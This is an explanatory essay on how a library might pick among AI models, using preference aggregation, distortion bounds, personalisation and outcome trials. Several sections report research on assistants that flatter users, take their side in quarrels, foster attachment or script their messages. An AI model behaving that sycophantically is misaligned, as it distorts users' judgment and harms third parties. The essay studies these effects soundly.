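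Gölz and colleagues also show that a rule called *maximal lotteries* matches the limit exactly, so no rule has a better guarantee when each person votes once. It picks an assistant at random, with the chances set so that no rival would beat the assistant drawn on average. Suppose a third of visitors rank three assistants A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each assistant then beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The rule gives each a one-in-three chance. Visitors might be annoyed at having to get used to a different assistant from one day to the next.

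With maximal lotteries, the library still makes its original mistake, because at β = 50 A beats both of its rivals and the rule picks A every time. The rule's advantage is that it limits how bad the result can be.

Borda's guarantee is weaker. Gölz and colleagues found that its worst distortion is at least about β when β is large, and no more than about β² / 4. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the bound for maximal lotteries, so about 10 when β is 10. They also found that asking people only for their favourite can do far worse, partly because similar options split the vote. If the library's list included five nearly identical versions of A, each would get about 16 first choices, and C would win with 20. The library should therefore collect full rankings.

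All these figures are worst cases, from populations that researchers constructed to make voting fail as badly as possible. In the library's case, the wrong choice lowered the average by only 6%. The theorems don't show how often real votes about chatbots go badly wrong. They also assume that people vote according to their own welfare, apart from random wavering. If a chatbot's flattery sways voters, the loss could be larger than the formula allows.

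Preference fine-tuning can have a similar problem, because developers usually fit a single score to everyone's votes and then train the model to raise that score while staying close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the original model tends to write. When the two match, the worst distortion grows only in proportion to β, at least for the version of the method they studied, which caps extreme scores. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is more a refinement of the first than a rebuttal.

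### One assistant, a menu or a recommendation

The library could avoid part of the conflict by offering more than one assistant. If every reader used A and every listener used C, the average would be 60.6, compared with 57 if everyone used B. Real populations may be divided enough for this to matter, since Americans in PRISM chose their most popular model only 45% of the time.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example of how much welfare can rise when different types of user get different replies. Two equally common types each get welfare of 1 from the reply they prefer and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same reply yields average welfare of one half, while giving each type its preferred reply yields 1.

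They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, used these comparisons to decide how often to serve each coffee, and checked the results against the ratings of people left out of the training. The six overlapping groups were everybody and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A method that took account of these groups had a distortion of 1.08 in its worst-served group, on average, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Learning a single policy from everyone's votes therefore left the worst-served group further behind than serving at random did, although it raised the average for the whole population.

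This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the groups partly by searching a separate portion of the data for people with unusual tastes, and they treated each person's ratings as a measure of her welfare. Coffee is also a favourable case, because people can tell at once whether they like it. In PRISM-X, where people judged chatbots, personalised training added little beyond pooled training.

The library can use this in three ways. A *single default* is the cheapest. The library pays for one contract, the staff learn one program, and visitors can get help from whoever is at the next computer. But if that default is B, each reader loses 2 points compared with A, and each listener loses 10 compared with C.

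A *menu* lets visitors use what they know about their own needs. It also requires them to try several assistants and judge them well, and many will open only the first one. Suppose A's icon comes first and all the readers are content with it. If none of the listeners switch to C, the average is 53.6. Just under half of the listeners have to switch for the menu to do as well as giving everybody B. If B is the starting point instead, a visitor who never switches still gets a decent assistant.

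A *recommendation* for each person saves visitors the work of comparing, but the library has to know which group each person belongs to. Suppose the library recommends A to readers and C to listeners, everyone follows the advice, and the library misclassifies the same percentage of each group. These recommendations do better than B alone only if that percentage is below about 22%. The librarians should check the error rate in each group, not just overall accuracy, because a system that recommended A to everyone would be right for 80% of visitors but would give an average of only 53.6.

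Asking people about disabilities, age or politics also takes away some of their privacy, and visitors may refuse to answer or answer falsely. More questions make the groups smaller. Brodkey and colleagues designed their method to learn from overlapping groups without dividing the data among every combination of them, but it still needs enough people in each group and a record of who belongs to it. And if the library bases its recommendations on votes, it will send visitors to the assistant that people like them prefer, even if another would serve them better.

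In this branch, I would make B the default, ask each new visitor whether she listens to replies, and suggest C if she does. This requires one question and one extra contract. If all the listeners accept, the average rises to 59, which is more than half of the possible gain. Adding A for the readers would raise it by another 1.6 points, but the library should check whether that small advantage is real before paying for a third assistant.

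## Measuring what assistants do to people

Adding assistant A for the readers would be worth the money only if A helped them. A reader can say she likes A's tables, but she may not know whether she makes fewer mistakes with them. The librarians therefore have to measure how well visitors do, and the right measure depends on what people use the assistant for.

| Use | Outcome to measure | When | Tempting substitute |
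|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | Whether the visitor ends up with the right answer | The same day | Whether the reply seemed clear |
| Learning | Marks in a test taken without the assistant | After the course | Exercises finished with its help |
| Decisions | Distance from the correct answer, or whether she would choose the same again | Once she knows the result | How confident she felt |
| Paid or unpaid work | Time taken and quality of the result | After each task | Her estimate of the time saved |
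| Mental health | Change on an established questionnaire | Before, and weeks or months later | Her mood after a chat |
| Relationships | Time with other people, how she finds it, quarrels mended | Over weeks or months | Whether the assistant understood her |
| Effects on others | What the recipient of a letter reports | After it arrives | The sender's satisfaction |

The substitutes are easier to collect, but they can lead to a different choice of assistant. Suppose the bookkeeping student finishes nine out of ten exercises with the assistant that gives worked answers, and six with the one that checks her attempts. In an exam without help, she might get five questions right after practising with the first and seven after practising with the second. A library that counted finished exercises would pick the first assistant for her, even though the second prepared her better for the exam.

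Theories of welfare give different weights to mood, knowledge and company, so the librarians should report these outcomes separately before combining any of them. They should also name the most important ones in advance. If they compare two equally good assistants on 20 unrelated outcomes, and accept any difference that chance would produce only one time in 20, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference.

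### How long to wait and what to compare

If an assistant gives a user the wrong bus time, the harm comes the same afternoon, while loneliness changes over weeks. Some effects also fade, so a single measurement can miss a harm that develops slowly or overstate a benefit that doesn't last.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the timing. Suppose 300 library visitors have each fallen out with a friend. The library gives 100 a flattering assistant, 100 a candid one and 100 no assistant. A month later, 45 people in the first group have made up with their friends, along with 60 in the second and 40 in the third. The flattering assistant did harm compared with the candid one, but a little good compared with no assistant. The library needs the first comparison to choose between the two assistants and the second to decide whether to offer an assistant at all.

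In either case, the study should assign people to assistants at random, because people who choose the flattering assistant may have had worse quarrels to begin with.

The effects in the best trials are mostly small, around 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. If an assistant raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the average user ends up ahead of 58% of the people who didn't use it, instead of 50%. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size needs about 400 people in each group, and nearly 1,600 to detect an effect of 0.1. If she also measures everyone beforehand, and scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, she needs only about half as many people. With 460 recruits split among three assistants, the librarians could detect a large difference in completed benefit claims, but they will have to rely on other people's trials for subtle effects on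 loneliness.

### When people judge their own results

Asking people whether an assistant helps them would be much cheaper, but even software developers, who know their work and can time it, can misjudge the effect. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the experiment, reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them considerably faster.

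That result comes from the tools of early 2025, which are now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but neither figure is precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and considers its own estimate unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

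Holding back tasks can hide a benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If she submits only those six, the experiment will show no time saved. The library would have the same problem if it asked regular users of assistant A to spend a month without it, since the people who rely on A most would be the most likely to refuse. It could pay them more, keep the period short or set everyone the same task. METR is considering all three.

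Developers' unwillingness to give up AI is some evidence that it helps them, but the first experiment is a reason to doubt their estimates of how much. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people, including its own staff, how AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers' estimates in the earlier experiment had differed from the measured times. The survey and the experiments covered different people and tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, a library that wants to know whether an assistant saves visitors time should measure how long they take with and without it.

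### When people prefer worse medical advice

Developers at least find out whether their code runs, but someone who takes antibiotics for a cold and recovers may come to trust the wrong treatment, because they would have recovered anyway.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied this problem in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. They showed 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore, India, pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. The campus's staff ranged from cleaners to researchers. In each pair, both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis. One then gave the advice in clinical guidelines, such as rest and fluids. The other recommended treatments that local doctors often prescribe against the guidelines: antibiotics, a drug to stop the diarrhoea, and an injection.

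Fifty-four people preferred the second chatbot for at least two of the three illnesses, too close to half of the participants to establish a majority. The difference by education was much clearer, with 64% of people with a degree preferring the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Many participants did not consider advice to rest a treatment. Some also found the prescribing chatbot more intelligent or more caring, although the two conversations were otherwise nearly identical.

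The researchers then showed another 100 people the same prescribing chatbot beside one that followed the guidelines and added a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. Many of the people in the first round therefore seem to have based their preferences on a lack of information that one sentence could supply. People with less schooling were still more likely than others to choose the prescriptions.

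The researchers recruited willing people on one campus and showed them screenshots about invented patients. Nobody acted on the advice, so the study used agreement with guidelines as a substitute for better health, which is reasonable for these illnesses. This measure also captures an effect on other people that no patient's rating would include. Overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, which kill over a million people a year worldwide.

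### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

Emotional support has no guideline to check replies against, so researchers have to follow the people who receive it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked with an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

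The researchers built five versions of one Llama model by adding or subtracting different amounts of a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest was formal and avoided any hint of friendship. Steering gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't undo its effects by talking to the model. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations.

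The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
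| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10) |

The gap in engagement between the warm and cold versions shrank as people tired of the warm ones and grew to like the cold ones. A library that asked for ratings after one session would have found an advantage for the warm versions almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month. *PRISM-X*, which found that relationship-seeking raises ratings, collected all its ratings in one session.

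Sadness at parting ("separation distress") rose in every group, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since people are also sad when a good holiday ends. Kirk and colleagues are more worried because participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to miss the assistant more while liking it less. That estimate is less certain than the averages because it depends on how the researchers sorted people's individual trends.

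The ranges for the health results are narrow enough to leave little room for warmth to have helped or harmed the average person over four weeks. The assistant improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. We can't learn much from a trial of this size about the rare user who falls into a crisis, and ten minutes of use a day is too little to take much time away from friends.

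The main trial also had no randomly chosen group without an assistant. In the researchers' second study, 1,506 people talked with the assistant once and filled in the questionnaires again about a month later. People in the main trial who spent the month discussing their emotions were in no better emotional health than this group, while those who discussed politics were in somewhat better health. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but people weren't randomly assigned between them, so this comparison is weaker than those in the table. Within the main trial, where the researchers assigned topics at random, emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones, a tiny difference but in a direction few people would have guessed.

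Engagement and attachment were highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 model was about halfway between the unaltered Llama and the moderately warm version. The candidates on a library's list may therefore already be near the level of warmth that people become most attached to.

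### Flattery and quarrels

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate warmth from flattery. Other researchers have varied agreement directly.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how readily responses from 11 models sided with the user. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models' responses cleared the poster 51% of the time.

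The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their past with an assistant. Half got a sycophantic assistant, which took their side about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who had the sycophantic assistant were about one point more certain that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger when another 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a reply to it from one of the two assistants.

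In the peer-reviewed version, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and reach the same conclusion. According to The Decoder, the effect persisted when the reply had a machine-like tone and when participants were told it came from an AI.

In these experiments, users preferred the assistant that made them less inclined to repair a relationship, but the results don't establish a loss of welfare, for two reasons. First, the experiments recorded what people said they were willing to do, not whether anyone later apologised. Second, when people brought quarrels from their own lives, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been in the right. A woman who stops apologising to a bullying brother, for example, is better off. When the user is at fault, much of the harm falls on someone who never saw the assistant and so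 couldn't rate it.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic assistants affect people's other relationships. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then imagined taking the same problem to someone close to them. The sycophantic group expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand than the neutral group did (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

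A longer experiment followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. It randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

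This effect is small and appeared on one of many measures, which the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. The sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on several others, including how well people felt understood by those around them. Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help a friend, because flattery could do the most damage there. In another study they ran, with 1,099 people and a single conversation each, the sycophantic assistant didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. That fits poorly with the results of Cheng and colleagues, although blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to make amends.

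In the last experiment, people still preferred the sycophantic assistant. After 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled assistants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from random picking. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so a library that had asked only about usefulness would have found no clear winner.

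### Flattery and decisions

Other evidence is more favourable to ordinary, mildly flattering assistants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a share fund, and choosing how much money to give a stranger. Many affected participants' pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, or talk with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

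Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The figure was 77% for the more sycophantic assistant.

The study compared people who leaned towards more of something, such as giving more money, with people who leaned towards less. Without a conversation, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.81, so the conversation had pulled people away from their first inclination. After a conversation with the more sycophantic assistant, it was about 1.00, nearly the same as with no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the effect of a sycophantic assistant, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

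Moving away from a first inclination isn't always an improvement. But on the tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On matters of taste, Conlon and Schwardmann had to rely on how certain people were that they had chosen well for themselves, which rose by about the same amount. This certainty is weak evidence of better choices, because the more sycophantic assistant made people even more certain while apparently reducing their errors by less.

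People rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, but they go in the opposite direction from the preferences in the experiments on quarrels. With 10,000 conversations, the two differences in ratings are unlikely to be due to chance.

### How both results could be right

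Much of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study and assistant | Compared with | Effect on people | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic | An assistant that withheld validation | Less willing to mend a quarrel | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic | A neutral assistant | Slightly less satisfied with their social lives | The sycophantic one, in a separate experiment |
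| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary | No conversation | Moved away from first leaning, fewer errors | No alternative to choose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, extra sycophantic | The ordinary assistant | Stayed closer to first leaning | The ordinary one, very slightly |

In the invented example, the flattering assistant mended fewer quarrels than the candid one but more than having no assistant. The same could be true of real assistants. An ordinary one may improve people's decisions by telling them things they didn't know, even while it favours their side, and a less flattering one may improve them more. All three studies are consistent with flattery by itself pushing people towards the view they started with. Their results differ only on whether useful information outweighs that effect, which Cheng and colleagues couldn't test because their study had no group that went without a conversation.

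The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or self-respect is at stake. These are more at stake when someone asks whether she is a good sister than when she estimates a tax. Their tasks included moral choices, such as how much to give a stranger, and the ordinary assistant had much the same effect on those as on the other tasks. But participants had no history with the stranger, so they had no past behavior toward the stranger to excuse.

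The preferences may also be consistent. People could like some agreement more than none, but lose interest when it becomes excessive. Cheng and colleagues compared little agreement with a normal amount, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount with a lot. The British trial found that preference rose with warmth up to a point and then fell. If the same is true of agreement, competition for users will push companies towards the level people like most and no further, but that level could still be bad for people in a quarrel.

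One experiment could test most of this. Researchers would repeat Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels with two added groups, one that just thinks for a few minutes and one that uses an unmodified commercial assistant. A month later, they would check who had made peace and what the other party thought of it.

The experiments may exaggerate how much the library's choice between real products matters. Ibrahim and colleagues had to run the neutral assistant's replies through the model a second time to remove the validation. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other commercial models, and all of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The library's candidates probably differ from each other less than the experimental assistants did. If so, choosing the most flattering one would harm visitors less than these trials suggest. The librarians could check by giving each candidate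 the same 50 descriptions of quarrels, written once from each side, and counting how often it tells both parties that they are right.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

Every participant in these trials knew they were in a study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use instead. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, so that nobody had to read them. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, adopt somebody else's moral judgments, or act against their own values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote whole romantic exchanges word for word and said how long to wait before sending each message, and the user immediately asked for the next line.

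The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the training of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered users.

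The feedback data have serious limits. Only some users rate conversations, and they may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have been thanking the assistant for a harmless part of one. Nobody knows how she would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. A lonely person might give a thumbs-up to any attentive answer, so the rating would reflect her situation more than the assistant's conduct. The classifier also makes mistakes, and a conversation that could mislead someone may not have done so.

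In some conversations, users later revealed what had happened. Those who had apparently taken up a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average, while those who had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own gave far fewer. Many in the latter group had said in the conversation that they regretted it, for instance after sending a message the assistant had written and deciding it didn't sound like them.

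Users can only mark an assistant down for harm they have noticed. A user who sends an apology the assistant scripted may notice the harm within a day, when her friend asks who wrote it. But a user who has come to believe that her colleagues are plotting against her has no reason to complain about the assistant that agreed. The library could catch more of the first kind of harm by asking for ratings a week after a letter has gone out, but it would have to check what the assistant told the user to catch the second.

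## Testing whether preferences pick the best assistant

The experiments on flattery recorded both what people preferred and how the assistant affected them, but each compared only two or three versions. With two versions, a coin toss picks the better one half the time, so a single correct pick is weak evidence that preferences identify the better assistant. To test whether they do, an evaluator needs to measure both preferences and outcomes for several assistants that people might actually be given.

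### The full design

Suppose several library services pool their visitors to test five assistants, A to E. Before the test starts, each visitor answers questions about her mood and loneliness, does a short task without help, and says what she wants from an assistant and which outcome matters most to her. Desmond might name a memoir that his grandchildren finish, and Ruth a benefit claim without mistakes. *A comparison of approaches to incorporate patient-selected and patient-ranked outcomes* (2025) describes the same idea in medical trials and explains that patients must choose their outcome before random assignment. Otherwise, a visitor whose assistant had cheered her up could decide afterwards that she had wanted cheerfulness.

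A computer then randomly assigns each visitor to one of the five assistants or to none for three months. She rates her assistant after the first session, after a month and at the end. Once the librarians have measured her outcomes, they give her access to all five assistants for two weeks, with the icons in random order, and log which one she uses. They count every visitor in her assigned group, even if she gave up after a week, because otherwise an assistant that drove away struggling visitors would seem to serve its users well.

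The librarians should hide the assistants' names throughout. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models each and showed them a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Before using the model, people whose page oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people whose page undersold it rated it at 4.79. Doing three tasks with the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the real model and not on the description. How much people's impressions changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not clearly to how well their tasks had gone. The page took its reasoning and creativity scores from LMArena's rankings, so a high leaderboard rank may itself raise a model's ratings among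 people who know about it.

### Comparing people and comparing assistants

A trial like this produces two kinds of correlation between ratings and outcomes, one across people who used the same assistant and one across the assistants' averages. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with outcomes scored from 0 to 10.

| | Rating of A | Outcome with A | Rating of B | Outcome with B |
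|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful visitors | 90 | 7 | 80 | 8 |
| Gloomy visitors | 70 | 5 | 60 | 6 |
| Average | 80 | 6 | 70 | 7 |

Whichever assistant they use, visitors who rate it 20 points higher do 2 points better, because cheerful people give higher ratings and also do better. A researcher who studied only A's users would conclude that high ratings go with good outcomes. But everyone does better with B, which has the lower ratings. To decide which one to install, the library has to compare the assistants with each other.

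*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case of the first kind. People who used Ash, an assistant for mental health support, on more days or for more minutes were functioning slightly better at week four, after adjusting for how they were functioning at the start. Each measure of use accounted for about 2% or less of the variation. Ash may have helped them, or people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep up a daily habit. In either case, another assistant might have helped them more.

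Two small studies compared several assistants. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people talked with one of three companies' models, and the conversations temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal concerns. People's ratings of the models didn't predict how far their values shifted, and the three models' ratings didn't detectably differ, so there was no clear favourite to test. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), 45 people spent 30 days learning mindfulness with a website, an ordinary chatbot or a specialised chatbot. People used the specialised chatbot most, but the study found no equally clear differences in how they felt. With about 15 people in each group, it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

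### Regret across five assistants

Suppose the library services' trial gives the following results. The benefit is the improvement in the main outcome over the group that got no assistant. "Kept it" is the share of each group who mostly used the same assistant when they could choose freely.

| Assistant | First rating | Rating after a month | Kept it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 69 | 66% | 0.04 SD |
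| B | 71 | 72 | 62% | 0.12 SD |
| C | 69 | 70 | 60% | 0.10 SD |
| D | 66 | 65 | 51% | 0.03 SD |
| E | 62 | 63 | 47% | 0.01 SD |

First ratings rank D and E correctly and put A only two places too high. The *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other, is 0.7, a value many researchers would call strong. A library that installed the top-rated assistant would still get a benefit of only 0.04 SD when the best one would give 0.12 SD, so its regret is 0.08 SD. Picking one of the five at random would do better, with an average regret of 0.06 SD.

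The correlation is high mainly because the ratings correctly put D and E at the bottom, and no library was going to choose those anyway. Conversely, if the benefits for A through E had been 0.12, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10, the rank correlation would be zero, yet the top-rated assistant would be the best one, so the regret would be zero. A measure should therefore be judged by the regret it causes. With only five assistants, the correlation is also unreliable, since ratings that were pure noise would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

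Each measure in the table has its own regret. Choosing by the ratings after a month would pick B and lose nothing. Later ratings can differ from first ones, as in the four-week British trial, where the friendlier versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points to 4. Choosing by what people kept using would pick A and lose 0.08 SD, the same as choosing by first ratings. One trial can't establish that ratings after a month always do better. To find out, evaluators would have to average the regret over many decisions, with different assistants, tasks and groups.

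### How many people the trial needs

Detecting a difference as small as 0.08 SD takes a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is roughly:

15.7 / (difference in SD)²

Detecting a difference of 0.08 SD requires about 2,450 people per group. If the librarians want to test for the same difference among screen-reader users alone, they need about 2,450 screen-reader users per group. If a fifth of the sample uses screen readers, each group must have about 12,250 people in total.

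Testing people beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final scores comes from initial differences between people. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, the librarians can multiply the number of participants by 1 − r².

| People needed for each assistant | Everyone | A subgroup of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No measure beforehand | 2,450 | 12,250 |
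| Correlation of 0.5 | 1,840 | 9,190 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 1,250 | 6,250 |

Six groups of 1,250 make 7,500 people, before allowing for dropouts. The library services can avoid the numbers in the last column by recruiting extra screen-reader users and weighting the overall average. The table's figures are for a single comparison named in advance, not for tests of all ten pairs of assistants.

One library with 150 visitors for each assistant could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 SD, or 0.23 SD with a good measure beforehand. The trial is still useful because the library has to choose an assistant even if the evidence is inconclusive. If two assistants differ by 0.08 SD and the library installs whichever has the better average in its trial, it will pick the right one about 76% of the time, even without measuring people beforehand. The library should not claim to have proved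 one assistant better, but its average regret is about 0.02 SD, half that of a coin toss.

Small trials exaggerate regret. Suppose all five assistants are equally good, and each has 500 users. By luck, one group will do better than the rest, and the top-rated assistant would appear about 0.05 SD worse than the apparent best. Luck can also make ratings look like a better guide to outcomes than they are. If more happy people end up in B's group, both B's rating and its outcomes will rise.

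*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this second problem in experiments by online companies. When analysts shuffle users who all had the same treatment into fake groups, they still find strong links between measures. One remedy is to split each group in two at random. The librarians can use one half's ratings to find the favourite assistant and that half's outcomes to find the apparent best, then use the other half to measure how much the two differ.

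### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Few libraries can wait a year for results, so they will want an earlier measure. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because measuring survival takes years. Researchers call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a *surrogate*.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for surrogates. Once researchers know how the surrogate has changed, knowing which treatment a patient received must not help them predict the final outcome. Ratings would meet this condition only if visitors who gave the same rating had the same prospects whichever assistants they had used. Ratings fail it in the five-assistant example, because B and C do far more good than their ratings would suggest and A does less.

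Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. Suppose the library wants to know whether bookkeeping students will pass an exam next year. Records of earlier students show that each extra mark in an unaided quiz after four weeks went with a 2-point higher chance of passing, and each extra hour of weekly practice with a 1.5-point higher chance. In the trial, students with B score 3 marks more than students with A but practise one hour less. The prediction is that B will raise the pass rate by:

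3 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 4.5 percentage points

This prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is that A's and B's students were comparable to begin with, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's condition, that the assistants affect the exam only through quiz marks and practice. This would fail if B also made students so confident that they skipped revision in the last month. The third is that quiz marks and practice predict exam results in the trial as they did for the earlier students. If those students used textbooks, an hour of practice with an assistant that does half the working may teach less than an hour with a textbook did.

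Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They estimated the link between early and late employment at three sites and used it to predict the programme's effect at a fourth. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the average effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from measuring it directly. Getting the same precision from direct measurement would take more than twice as many participants. But researchers can't check Prentice's condition when the treatment is in one dataset and the final outcome is in another, so somebody has to run at least one long trial. Athey and colleagues suggest building a shared collection of surrogates that have passed such checks.

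A good prediction of the later outcome can be much more useful than the early measure alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers predicted a policy's effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the predictions were indistinguishable from the true effect. But policies chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy.

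Sigerson and colleagues report what 26 experts, from 15 online companies and four universities, had learned about early measures. The experts agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also tended to judge an early measure by whether it led to the same decision as the later one, which is close to judging it by regret. However, the final outcomes were mostly commercial, such as how often people come back, so this is evidence that early use predicts later use, but it doesn't show that either predicts welfare.

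The exceptions are also the cases most like flattery. Facebook stopped filtering clickbait for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, and people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. If flattery affects users the way clickbait does, a two-week trial could favour the wrong assistant.

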